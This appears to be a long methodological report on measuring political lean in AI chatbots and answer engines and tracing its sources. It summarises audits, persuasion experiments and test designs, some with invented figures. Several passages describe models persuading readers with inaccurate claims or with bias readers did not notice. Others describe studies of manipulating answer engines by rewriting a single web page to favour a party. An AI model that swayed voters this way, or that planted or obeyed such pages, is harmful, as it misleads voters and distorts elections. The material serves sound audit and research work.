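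Bruinsma and colleagues did score stance, before the Swedish election of September 2026. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks and three framings (neutral, positive and negative), and collected 148,302 responses from six models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned the six labels listed earlier. To calculate a model's position on a proposal, the researchers scored the labels from +2 (only pro) to −2 (only con) and averaged them, leaving out refusals. On introducing a third legal gender, for example, Grok 4.3 produced 11 responses labelled only pro, 1 mostly pro, 25 neutral, 17 mostly con and 20 only con, along with 3 refusals. Its position was therefore

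(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok was also well to their right on several questions about migration and crime. But a year earlier, American readers had rated a previous version of Grok as the most left-wing model. The two tests used different versions, languages, tasks and scorers, so neither result shows that Grok has a permanent lean.

A model that writes 74 balanced texts gets the same average score, 0, as one that writes 37 one-sided texts for each side. Bruinsma and colleagues therefore also report the most common label. With neutral framing, at least half of ChatGPT's responses were balanced on 77 of the 107 proposals. At least half of Grok's responses were entirely supportive on 50 proposals, and at least half of DeepSeek's were on 38. No model mostly opposed any proposal.

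The lack of opposition may come from the prompts. In the study's English example, the neutral version asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already invites a supportive answer. Some proposals were left-wing and others right-wing, so supporting a proposal isn't the same as leaning left.

All six models were closest on average to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The scale also favours moderate parties. Parties could score only ±1 or ±2 on each proposal, so a model that was neutral on everything would appear closest to the party with the fewest strong positions. The human check of Gemini's labels, on a sample of 540 responses, was not yet complete.

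### What a pooled score hides

In May 2026, Forum AI published results for more than 3,100 questions put to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". Because failing on any one of the three is enough, an accurate, balanced answer that cited a poor source would count as a failure, just as a false and partisan one would.

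Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. If the three kinds of failure were independent and the other two were equally common, each of those would need a rate of about 60% to produce the total:

1 − 0.64 × 0.40 × 0.40 ≈ 0.90

But failures needn't be independent. If every answer in the 90% had poor sources, anywhere from 0% to 90% of answers could also be biased. The pooled figure therefore gives almost no information about lean.

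The 90% figure also combines four different products. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* gives Forum AI's accuracy scores as 91.1% for ChatGPT, 75.4% for Gemini, 58.9% for Claude and 57.1% for Grok. It says the first three tended to present facts with a left-wing slant and Grok with a right-wing one. A voter choosing a chatbot would learn more from these separate results than from the combined figure.

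Pooling results can make systems look better as well as worse. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit of 12,600 responses from six chatbots to questions about the day's news. Many of the chatbots scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions, but these overall scores did not show important weaknesses, including differences between regions.

OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. But most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 100 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political responses were biased. If only one in 1,000 were political, it would mean 10%.

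## Finding out where a lean comes from

Scoring shows which way an answer leans, but the same score can have several causes. An answer might favour votes at 16 because most web pages on the subject do, because the answer engine retrieved the ones that do, or because the model would produce that lean whatever pages it was given. The company may also have given the model hidden instructions, or the user may have asked a loaded question. An auditor needs to know the cause because it determines who could correct the lean.

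| Where the lean comes from | Test | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Pages available on the web | Score a wide sample of pages on the subject | Publishers |
| Pages the engine retrieves | Keep the model and swap or reorder the pages | The company that runs the search |
| The model's way of summarising | Keep the pages and change the model, or turn web search off | The model's developer |
| Hidden instructions | Add or remove an instruction | The company that runs the product |
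| The user's wording | Reword the question | The user, or the company if trivial rewording changes the answer |
| The user's profile | Change only the stated identity | The company, or a user who can turn personalisation off |

Without these tests, a regulator might press a developer to retrain its model when the lean actually comes from newspapers blocking the developer's crawler.

### Dividing a lean into parts

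Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, worked out a way to separate the effect of ranking from the effect of the material being ranked. They collected Twitter's top results for 25 political queries during a week of US primary debates in December 2015, along with more than 8.2 million tweets that contained those queries. Each tweet got a score from −1 (Republican) to +1 (Democratic), based on its author's apparent politics. The average for all matching tweets is the input bias, and the average for the top results, weighted by rank, is the output bias. The ranking accounts for the difference:

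output bias = input bias + ranking bias

For "Bernie Sanders", the results had a lean of 0.71, of which 0.55 came from the people who tweeted about Sanders and 0.16 from the ranking. For "Jeb Bush", the lean was −0.31. People tweeting about Bush leaned slightly Democratic (0.09), but the ranking put Republicans at the top (−0.40). Sorting the tweets by number of retweets would have had a similar effect (−0.46), so the ranking may simply have favoured popular tweets.

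A written answer needs one more term, because a model rewrites what the search returns:

lean of answer = lean of available pages + (lean of retrieved pages − lean of available pages) + (lean of answer − lean of retrieved pages)

The first bracket is the lean added by retrieval, and the last is the lean added by writing. Nobody can collect every web page on a subject, so the figure for available pages depends on the auditor's sample. The last bracket combines the effects of the model, its instructions and the user, and separate tests are needed to tell them apart.

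### A worked example

An auditor can't choose which pages the model reads in a consumer product, but can build a replica by saving the pages the engine cited and giving them to the same model through its developer interface. Suppose an auditor does this for "Should the voting age be lowered to 16?", with equal space as the baseline. Each row below is the average of 100 answers, with a standard error of 1.5 points. Each row after the replica's shows the result of changing one thing in the replica. The figures are invented.

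| Run | Average lean towards lowering |
|---|---|
| The product as voters see it | 22 points |
| Replica with the same model and pages | 20 points |
| Different model | 18 points |
| Pages in reverse order | 19 points |
| Equal numbers of pages from each side | 3 points |
| No pages (web search off) | 4 points |
| Question reworded as "Should the voting age stay at 18?" | 18 points |
| User says they are conservative | 17 points |

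The difference between two rows has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so differences of less than about 4 points could be due to chance. Only balancing the pages and removing them clearly reduced the lean, which suggests that the pages caused it. The product leaned 2 points more than the replica, which is at best weak evidence of a hidden instruction.

The auditor still has to find out whether the engine favoured slanted pages or few others were available. Suppose that 300 pages gathered from several search engines lean 5 points towards lowering the age, while the pages the engine retrieved lean 21 and its answer leans 20. The available pages then account for 5 points of the answer's lean, retrieval adds 16, and the model's writing removes 1. Retrieval added most of the lean, so the company should look at its search system first, as retraining the model would achieve little.

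### Rewording and instructions

The rewording test in the table holds the pages fixed, but in a real product a reworded question can also bring back different pages. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, made trivial edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's". They scored the similarity of the source lists from 0 to 1, giving more weight to sources near the top. For AI Overviews, the similarity was 0.69 when they ran the same query twice and 0.49 after an edit. For ranked results, it fell less, from 0.86 to 0.74. When the sources of an overview changed more, its text usually did too (a correlation of 0.62).

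Retrieving different pages doesn't always change the conclusion, though. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) tested an automated fact-checker that uses a made-up document about the claim to search for evidence. Slanting that document changed roughly half the pages retrieved but had only a modest effect on the verdicts. A summary of an open policy debate may be easier to shift than a verdict on a factual claim. The rewording test is therefore best run twice, once with the pages fixed and once with the search live.

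Changing one thing at a time can also miss combined effects. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) uses a design that catches them. A model answers policy questions from either the top five retrieved documents or a balanced five, with or without an instruction warning that the documents may be unbalanced. If *L* is the average lean, the effect of the instruction is

*L*(retrieved documents, instruction) − *L*(retrieved documents, no instruction)

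and the same subtraction for the balanced documents shows whether the effect depends on what the model reads. An instruction might, for example, remove 8 points of lean from answers based on slanted documents and have no effect on the rest.

Here the researchers wrote the instruction themselves, but hidden instructions in consumer products are much harder to test. Grossman and colleagues found that 33.4% of AI Overviews on debate questions began with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Google builds overviews with a similar lightweight Gemini model. Different instructions could explain the gap, but so could different sources, since the two systems cited mostly different pages. Google could distinguish between these explanations by running both systems on the same pages, but outsiders can't run that test.

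### Turning web search off

*Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) shows why this test matters. In the last week before Japan's lower-house election in February 2026, Miyazaki and Hall sent 36,300 queries to five models with web search, asking them to recommend one of 11 parties to invented voters. When a voter stated a left-wing view, such as opposition to changing the constitution, the models tended to recommend the Japanese Communist Party. Yet on every issue where that party took a left-wing position, at least one other party did too.

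The paper's abstract attributes this pattern to which pages AI systems can access. They can read the Communist Party's website, including its newspaper, but major Japanese news outlets block AI crawlers. The citations partly support this explanation. Party websites, mainly the Communists', were the leading type of source in 42.2% of GPT-5 Mini's answers. But both versions of xAI's Grok relied most on national newspapers, and one of those versions had the largest shifts towards the Communists.

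The paper's supplement contains stronger evidence against the explanation. In March, Miyazaki and Hall repeated the experiment with web search off, and left-wing views still made all four retested models more likely to recommend the Communists. The effect was about as strong as before in GPT-4o Mini and Grok, and much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among newer models, a left-wing view raised the chance of a Communist recommendation in GPT-5.4 by 56 percentage points with search and 60 without it, and in Claude Opus 4.6 by 43 points with search and 42 without it.

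Live search therefore can't be the main cause of the lean in several of these models, though it may contribute in others. The party's open website could still matter if developers used its pages in training, because turning off search doesn't remove what a model has learned. An auditor could test the effect of live sources more directly by deleting the party's pages from a saved set of sources, or by adding articles from the newspapers that block AI crawlers.

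Miyazaki and Hall also varied the sources by letting the same Grok model search posts on X as well as the web. The Communists' share of recommendations fell by 1.0 percentage point, and the share of Reiwa, another left-wing party, rose by 1.9 points. This comparison isolates the effect of the sources better than one based on Damião and colleagues, who used Copilot with web access and ChatGPT without it. Those are different products, so any difference between them could have several causes, including web access.

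### Different pages for search and AI answers

In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues ran 11,500 queries through Google Search and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and recorded any AI Overview that appeared. They measured how far the sources overlapped with Jaccard similarity:

similarity = pages on both lists / distinct pages on either list

The average was 0.18 between overviews and ranked results, 0.16 between Gemini and ranked results, and 0.11 between Gemini and overviews. With about nine pages on each list, a similarity of 0.18 means that the lists share roughly three. (The audit of trending searches, in which about 30% of overview sources were missing from the first page, counted websites rather than individual pages, which makes the overlap look larger.)

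Chance variation explains only part of the low overlap. When the same search was run twice, the similarity was 0.78 for ranked results, 0.66 for overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Low overlap also occurs without AI, since Google's ranked results had even less in common with Bing's than with the overviews' sources. The study didn't score the pages' political lean, and two lists with no pages in common can still lean the same way.

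It did compare credibility for questions about US politicians. Among rated sources, 11.4% in overviews and 15.0% in Gemini had medium or low credibility, compared with 10.6% in ranked results. The gap for overviews is less than one percentage point, and only about half the sources had a rating. A press release from NJIT, the New Jersey university where most of the researchers work, overstates this by reporting that most political searches produced overviews with less credible sources.

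Publishers' own choices also affect the mix. Twenty-one popular publishers, including The New York Times, the BBC and Reuters, appeared in ranked results and overviews but never in Gemini's citations. All of them block Google-Extended in their crawler settings, which keeps their pages out of Gemini. Google says this block doesn't affect overviews, but sites that use it were also less likely to appear in overviews than in ranked results, and the study can't show why.

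### Which publishers an engine relies on

Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, examined how exposed political answers are to manipulation by outsiders. In May 2026, they collected 3,861 answers about the policies of 13 American and Japanese parties from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with web search. They classified each cited source by how hard it is for an outsider to publish there. Anyone can post on an open platform or set up a website, but editors decide what a newspaper publishes.

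The models cited very different sources. In answers about American parties, 67.2% of GPT-5's citations were to the party's own website, compared with 16.5% of Claude's. Claude mostly cited the media and other organisations. Open platforms and self-published sites made up 12.9% of Gemini's citations and at most 0.1% of GPT-5's. A false claim on such a site would be more likely to reach Gemini's answers, though the study measured only exposure, not whether any manipulation succeeded. GPT-5's heavy use of party websites also has a drawback, because a party's site is a reliable guide to its official position but a poor source of criticism.

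Mochizuki and Noguchi also conclude that ruling parties are more exposed than opposition parties. In the US, GPT-5 took 10.3% of its citations from the party's own site when asked about the ruling party, and 86.8% when asked about the opposition. But the ruling group was only the Republicans, while the opposition group combined the Democrats with the Green, Libertarian and Constitution parties. Small parties get little press coverage, so an engine has fewer pages to cite besides the parties' own sites. Comparing only the Republicans and Democrats would be a better test, ideally before and after a change of government.

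Telling the models that the user was progressive, conservative or uninformed made almost no difference to the types of publisher they cited. The models could still have been tailoring their sources politically, because replacing a left-wing newspaper with a right-wing one leaves the type unchanged. In Hagar's experiment, which scored the political lean of the sources, a memory that the user was a Republican did shift citations to the right.

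### One rewritten page and a stated identity

In *VoteGEO-Bench*, Zhang and Xiao (2026) measured how much influence a single publisher could have. They gave three models saved web pages about the 2024 US presidential election and Japan's 2026 election, with web search off. They replaced only one page with a version rewritten to give a chosen party more visibility. To measure noise, they also regenerated answers without changing any pages.

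On average, the different types of rewriting changed the chosen party's visibility only slightly, by between −0.2 and 2.8 percentage points across three measures. Half of these 36 averages remained statistically significant after corrections for repeated questions and multiple tests. None remained significant when the rewriting didn't aim to help a particular party, which makes sense because 92% of the American pages mentioned both major parties.

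Small gains can look large for small parties. The least popular Japanese parties got the most words of any party in 2.3% of answers, and the most effective type of rewriting raised that share by 1.2 percentage points. That is a relative increase of 51%, but it affects only about one answer in 80.

Zhang and Xiao also kept the pages fixed and changed only the information the model had about the user. The table shows the Democrats' share of the words about the two major parties in American answers. It also shows the gain from one of the two most effective rewrites of a single page.

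| Model | No stated identity | User is a Democrat | User is a Republican | Gain from one rewritten page, no stated identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 56.5% | 61.1% | 49.5% | 1.4 points |
| GPT-5 Mini | 50.1% | 54.3% | 50.9% | 1.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.0% | 57.8% | 54.8% | 1.5 points |

The Democrats' share was higher when users said they were Democrats than when they said they were Republicans, by 11.6 points in GPT-4o Mini, 3.4 in GPT-5 Mini and 3.0 in Gemini. These gaps were all larger than the effect of the rewritten page, but each combines the effects of two opposite identities, as in the experiments that compared opposing answers. Compared with stating no identity, claiming to be a Democrat raised the Democrats' share by 4.6, 4.2 and 1.8 points respectively. That effect was clearly larger than the page's in the two GPT models and about the same in Gemini. In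 GPT-5 Mini, even a Republican identity slightly raised the Democrats' share, as did every other profile tested, so part of the effect may come from giving the model any profile at all.

The experiment assumes that the engine has already retrieved the rewritten page. On the live web, many pages would never be retrieved, and others would soon stop being retrieved. In the Japanese data, only 3% to 9% of the pages cited on a given issue appeared on every day sampled. A campaign could also rewrite many pages at once, which the experiment didn't test. Like Damião and colleagues' counts of mentions, the visibility measures don't distinguish criticism from praise.

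## What persuasion benchmarks can and cannot tell an auditor

Tracing a lean to its source shows who could correct it, but not whether it changes any reader's opinion. Several research teams have built persuasion benchmarks, repeatable tests of how far a model's text or conversation shifts the opinions of real people or of another model simulating a reader. Most measure what a model can do when researchers instruct it to persuade, whereas an auditor wants to know how an answer engine affects a voter's opinion when the voter asks an ordinary question.

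### Conversations designed to persuade

The largest benchmark, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. They moved opinions by 9.4 points in the average condition, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

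Some participants instead read a single 200-word message, about the length of a written search answer. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41%) more than reading its message did, and talking to GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points (52%) more. These figures imply that each model's message alone moved people about 7 points, roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The advantage of conversation may therefore depend on the setting, but static text can persuade people without a conversation.

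Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight persuasion strategies. The most effective was an instruction to supply facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. But with the facts-and-evidence instruction, only 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The errors probably didn't cause the extra persuasion, because telling a Llama model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

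An auditor could therefore count the checkable claims an answer makes for each side, as well as score its overall stance. However, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that the same instruction gave no overall advantage. The study tested seven newer models on 19,145 people, using the minimum wage and university tuition for immigrants without legal status as topics. The instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok. But GPT-5 raised support for its side by 20.4 percentage points with a plain instruction and 11.0 with this one, and GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7.

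The two studies use points to measure different things. Hackenburg and colleagues report average movement on an agreement scale, while Chen and colleagues report the change in the share of people who take a side. Suppose ten people in a hundred move from 45 to 55 on the scale and nobody else moves. Average agreement rises by 1 point, but the share above the midpoint rises by 10 percentage points.

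Chen and colleagues also compared AI with campaign advertising. On immigration, conversations with the models raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words, so the comparison partly reflects how much material people received.

Opinions about well-known candidates seem harder to move. In December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* on chatbots that argued for candidates in real elections. The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants. After about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the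 effect might differ for someone who thinks they are just looking something up. According to a commentary published with the study, models can also spread more inaccuracies for one side than the other, even when instructed to be truthful.

### Why longer answers persuade more

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI persuades better than skilled people do. It compared newer models with laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions, across 18,978 conversations. In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points on a 100-point scale. The debaters moved them by 8.3 points before coaching.

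The researchers then limited the models to messages of about 50 words, sent at human speed. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. This suggests that the models' advantage comes largely from how much they can say, which is far less in an AI Overview.

Participants were also poor at spotting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. An auditor therefore has to check an answer's claims to know whether they are accurate, rather than rely on readers' impressions.

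### How long the effects last

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 study, 2,782 participants rated the same issues again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

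The remaining effect is small, but it suggests that participants weren't merely giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Because the effect shrinks over time, a conversation in the last week of a campaign could matter more than a more persuasive one the previous winter.

These rates of decay come from conversations, and a reader may forget a search answer sooner. But people search repeatedly, and further answers with the same lean might renew the effect. Neither follow-up tested either possibility, so an auditor shouldn't estimate a search answer's effect after a month as 40% of its initial effect.

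### Slanted text without an instruction to persuade

Studies in which a model gives slanted information but isn't told to change the reader's mind are closer to search. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968. Some people read Wikipedia's account. Others read a default GPT-4o summary or one prompted to have a liberal or conservative framing. All the versions were factually accurate.

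Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). To convert the differences to a 100-point scale, we can divide each by 4, the distance from 1 to 5, and multiply by 100.

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | On a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
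| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | +2.5 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.20 | +5.0 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −2.8 |

The default summary is the best guide here to how an ordinary answer might affect opinion, and its effect was small (Cohen's *d* of 0.14). The effect was statistically significant for the whole sample, but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. Wikipedia's text may differ from GPT-4o's in style as well as political lean. The gap of about 8 points between the liberal and conservative versions is better evidence that framing matters, because the same model wrote both.

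*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) similarly kept a chatbot's facts the same and changed only the values it emphasised, such as pacifism or low public spending. In this small study, the framing shifted people's budget choices. An auditor who only counted the claims on each side would have missed this kind of slant.

Openly partisan chatbots can also influence people. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* describes experiments in which 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats used versions of ChatGPT, some with a liberal or conservative bias. People tended to adopt the chatbot's position, even when it conflicted with their own party's. One experiment used obscure issues such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, so many participants probably had no settled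 view.

A model can also influence people while helping them write. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports an early experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as those who wrote without AI. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Participants' opinions moved towards the side the suggestions favoured, and most didn't notice the bias.

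Warning people about the bias before they wrote, or explaining it afterwards, didn't reduce the shift. The 2017 alerts on ranked lists did reduce the effect, perhaps because those readers had other pages to turn to. Accepting a suggestion also makes it part of the writer's own argument, which may persuade them in a way that reading doesn't. The writing experiments show that people can be influenced by a bias they don't notice, but the results can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in search.

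### When models only discuss an issue

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) instead tests whether a model's influence resembles that of a good discussion. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models about one of 12 policy topics or, in the control group, about travel. The models were not instructed to persuade. The researchers compared the changes in opinion with those from earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues in small groups.

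On average, individual ratings moved by 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for US politics and 1.30 for AI policy. These figures count movement in either direction, including the changes people make whenever they answer a question twice, so they aren't comparable with the 9.4 points in the persuasion study. The direction of change is more informative. Average opinion on the 65 proposals tended to shift in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, a pattern the control group didn't show.

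People may change their opinion because they learned something, so a change of opinion doesn't prove manipulation. Matching a deliberative poll doesn't prove that a model is neutral either, because this uses the poll as the baseline, and the poll's results depend on its briefing material and can go out of date.

A persuasion ranking is a poor guide to everyday influence. Chen and colleagues found that Claude models were the most persuasive when instructed to persuade, and Grok the least. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in the models' effects on opinion when the models only discussed an issue. Participants still rated GPT-5 as less compelling and enjoyable than most of the others, so their ratings were also a poor guide to a conversation's influence.

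### Simulated audiences and model judges

Automated benchmarks save time and money by replacing human readers with a model. In one design, researchers tell the model to act as a voter with a given age, party and opinion, and ask it for a rating before and after showing it a text. In another, a model predicts which of two texts would persuade more people.

To check the predictions, researchers have to test the same texts on people. A high correlation between predicted and real effects isn't enough, because the predicted effects can still be the wrong size. Suppose four answers move real readers by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and simulated readers by 5, 10, 15 and 20. The correlation is perfect, and the simulation correctly identifies the most influential answer, but every predicted effect is five times the real one. An auditor should also compare the errors for left-leaning and right-leaning texts.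 If simulated readers are easier to move to the left than real readers are, the simulation will overstate the influence of left-leaning answers.

Some evidence suggests that a trained model can recognise persuasive text. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would move a person, then had it choose the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. Open-source models moved real participants 2.32 points further with this selection than without it. For commercial models, the average gain was 0.63 points. The predictions must therefore have contained some useful information.

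That result doesn't show that a model can predict the size of an effect, or that a model without such training can stand in for voters. It also comes from replies that were all written to persuade. The differences between two search answers may be much smaller and harder to predict.

A judge that scores features of the text can misjudge how persuasive it is, even when it applies its criteria correctly. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion between 13 groups of conversations. But in the study by Chen and colleagues, a judge that rewarded evidence would have scored GPT-5's replies under the facts-and-evidence instruction higher than its plain replies, even though those replies moved people only about half as far.

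Automated benchmarks are most useful for screening. An auditor could use one to choose 20 answers out of 2,000 for human testing. Adding some answers chosen at random would be sensible, since the benchmark may have missed influential ones. The benchmark's simulated reader also processes every word, so it can't measure how many people would skim an answer or scroll past it.

### From a benchmark to an answer engine

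A typical persuasion benchmark differs from ordinary search in several ways:

| Feature | Persuasion benchmark | Answer engine | Likely error if an auditor uses the benchmark's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Argue for one side | Answer the question | Too high |
| Topic | Researchers assign it | The user chooses it | Could be either |
| Attention | Researchers pay people to take part | People can skim or leave | Too high |
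| Length | Several exchanges, often 600 words or more | Often one short answer | Too high |
| Other sources | Usually none | Links beside and below the answer | Probably too high |

The evidence roughly indicates how much some of these differences matter. Replacing a conversation with a short message reduced the effect from about 10 points to 7. Removing the instruction to persuade may reduce it further, since the default history summaries moved people by only 2.5 points, though the topics and participants were different. But a sufficiently one-sided text can be influential without that instruction. The health summaries tested by Xu and colleagues moved attitudes by the equivalent of about 8 points on a 100-point scale.

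It is harder to account for how people choose what to search for. Someone who looks up an unfamiliar ballot measure may want guidance and be easy to influence, while someone who searches for a candidate they already support may be looking for reasons to keep supporting them. Assigning topics at random mixes these people with others who would never have searched for those topics.

An auditor can't safely treat a benchmark's figure as an upper limit on the influence of AI-written search answers. Most of the differences between the benchmark and search make the figure too high, but people may be less guarded with a search engine than with a chatbot they know is arguing with them. An auditor also can't subtract a fixed amount for each difference, because the amount may depend on the answer. Links, for example, may matter much more under a one-sided answer than under a balanced one. Testing the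 search answers themselves is a better solution.

### Adapting a benchmark to real answers

An auditor can keep a benchmark's opinion questions and random assignment but replace the persuasive texts with answers saved from real products. Saved answers also let everyone in a group read the same words, which avoids a problem with chatbot experiments described in *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026). Two people who get the same chatbot soon have different conversations, because it responds to what each of them writes. Assigning chatbots at random therefore shows the effect of getting one chatbot rather than another, but not the effect of any particular thing it wrote.

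The adapted test works as follows:

1. Collect answers to one question from several products, on several days and in several wordings. Score their lean against a stated baseline.
2. Choose answers that lean in opposite directions but have similar lengths and numbers of checkable claims. Otherwise, the longer answers might move people further simply because they contain more.
3. Ask readers for their opinion, assign each of them one answer at random, and ask again. Leave the wording of the answers alone, and don't tell readers that the text is trying to persuade them.
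4. Report the difference in average opinion between the two groups:

difference = average after answers leaning towards − average after answers leaning against

Suppose an auditor finds ten answers that lean 20 points towards lowering the voting age to 16, and ten that lean 20 points towards keeping it at 18. One group of people reads the first ten and another group reads the second ten. Afterwards, support for lowering the age averages 54 out of 100 in the first group and 50 in the second, a difference of 4 points. (These figures are invented.)

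As with the opposing snippets, this gap overstates the effect of a single answer. Adding a group that reads a baseline answer would show how much each side contributes. In the history experiment, for example, the liberal version accounted for 0.20 points of the 0.31-point gap between the two framings, and the conservative version for 0.11.

The auditor can also estimate how much opinion shifts for each point of lean. The two sets of answers are 40 points apart in lean and produced opinions 4 points apart, or 0.1 points of opinion per point of lean. At that rate, a product whose typical answer leans 5 points towards lowering the age would move readers by about half a point compared with a neutral answer. This assumes that the effect is proportional to the lean, which the auditor can check by including answers with a moderate lean.

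Using several answers on each side is important because one may simply be better written than another. If σ is the standard deviation of the effects of different answers with the same lean, τ is the standard deviation of readers' opinions after allowing for their earlier ratings, *m* is the number of answers per side and *n* is the number of readers per side, the standard error of the difference is roughly

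√(2σ² / *m* + 2τ² / *n*)

If the standard deviation is 2 points between answers (σ) and 15 points between readers (τ), a test with 1,000 readers per side has a standard error of 2.9 points with one answer per side and 1.1 points with ten. A 4-point difference would be inconclusive with one answer per side but strong evidence with ten. Recruiting more readers wouldn't fix this, because one answer per side would still leave a standard error of 2.8 points with a million readers.

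How the auditor picks the answers also determines what the result means. The most one-sided answers in the collection show how much influence the product could have at its worst, while a random sample shows its usual influence. If every answer leans the same way, the auditor can compare them with a baseline answer, or write mirror-image versions and state clearly that these did not come from any product.

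## Testing readers with a ranked list and a written answer

The adapted test measures how much slanted answers shift readers' opinions, but a ranked list of the same slanted pages might shift them just as much. To find out whether the format matters, researchers need two more groups of readers, who see lists instead of answers.

### Setting up the groups

Suppose the question is again whether to lower the voting age to 16.

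1. **Choose the pages.** Collect real web pages and score each one. Make one set of ten with eight pages for lowering the age and two against, and another with eight against and two for.
2. **Build both formats from each set.** The list shows titles and extracts that link to saved copies of the pages. A language model writes the answer from the same ten pages and nothing else.
3. **Score the lean of each list and answer** against a baseline chosen in advance.
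4. **Assign readers at random** to one of the four versions, with all the groups running at the same time.
5. **Ask for their opinion** on a scale from 0 to 100.

As in the adapted benchmark, each side needs several sets of pages and several answers.

An AI-written answer may be more one-sided than the ranked list even when both draw on the same pages. Researchers can keep such answers, and the result will then include any slant the model added. Or they can generate many answers and use only those whose lean matches the list's, which isolates the effect of the format more strictly. Researchers should state in their plan which they will do.

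The answer's layout should also stay the same throughout. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), an experiment on chat-style search, found that showing sources in a sidebar increased agreement with the answer's claims, compared with showing no sources. Three other ways of displaying sources had no significant effect, so the sidebar result could be due to chance, but keeping the layout fixed is an easy precaution.

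Running the groups at different times would undo the random assignment. The fact-checking study *Althea* (2026) randomly assigned 640 people to three conditions and later recruited another 321 to search on their own. The two samples had similar characteristics, but *Althea* rightly treats comparisons with the later group as weaker evidence, because the news or the pool of volunteers may have changed in between.

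Two more groups are useful. One reads nothing about the voting age, so researchers can measure how far each version moved people from where they started. The other sees the real results page, with any AI Overview above the list, so researchers can check whether the constructed versions resemble what voters see.

### Calculating the format effect

The table gives invented averages for support for lowering the voting age.

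| Format | Pages mostly for lowering | Pages mostly against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | 56 | 48 | 8 |
| Ranked list | 55 | 49 | 6 |

The format effect is the gap between the two leans with the answer, minus the same gap with the list:

format effect = (56 − 48) − (55 − 49) = 2 points

If the standard deviation of opinions is 20 points, this is a Cohen's *d* of 0.10. Each gap combines shifts in opposite directions, so a single answer moves a reader only about 1 point further than a single list does.

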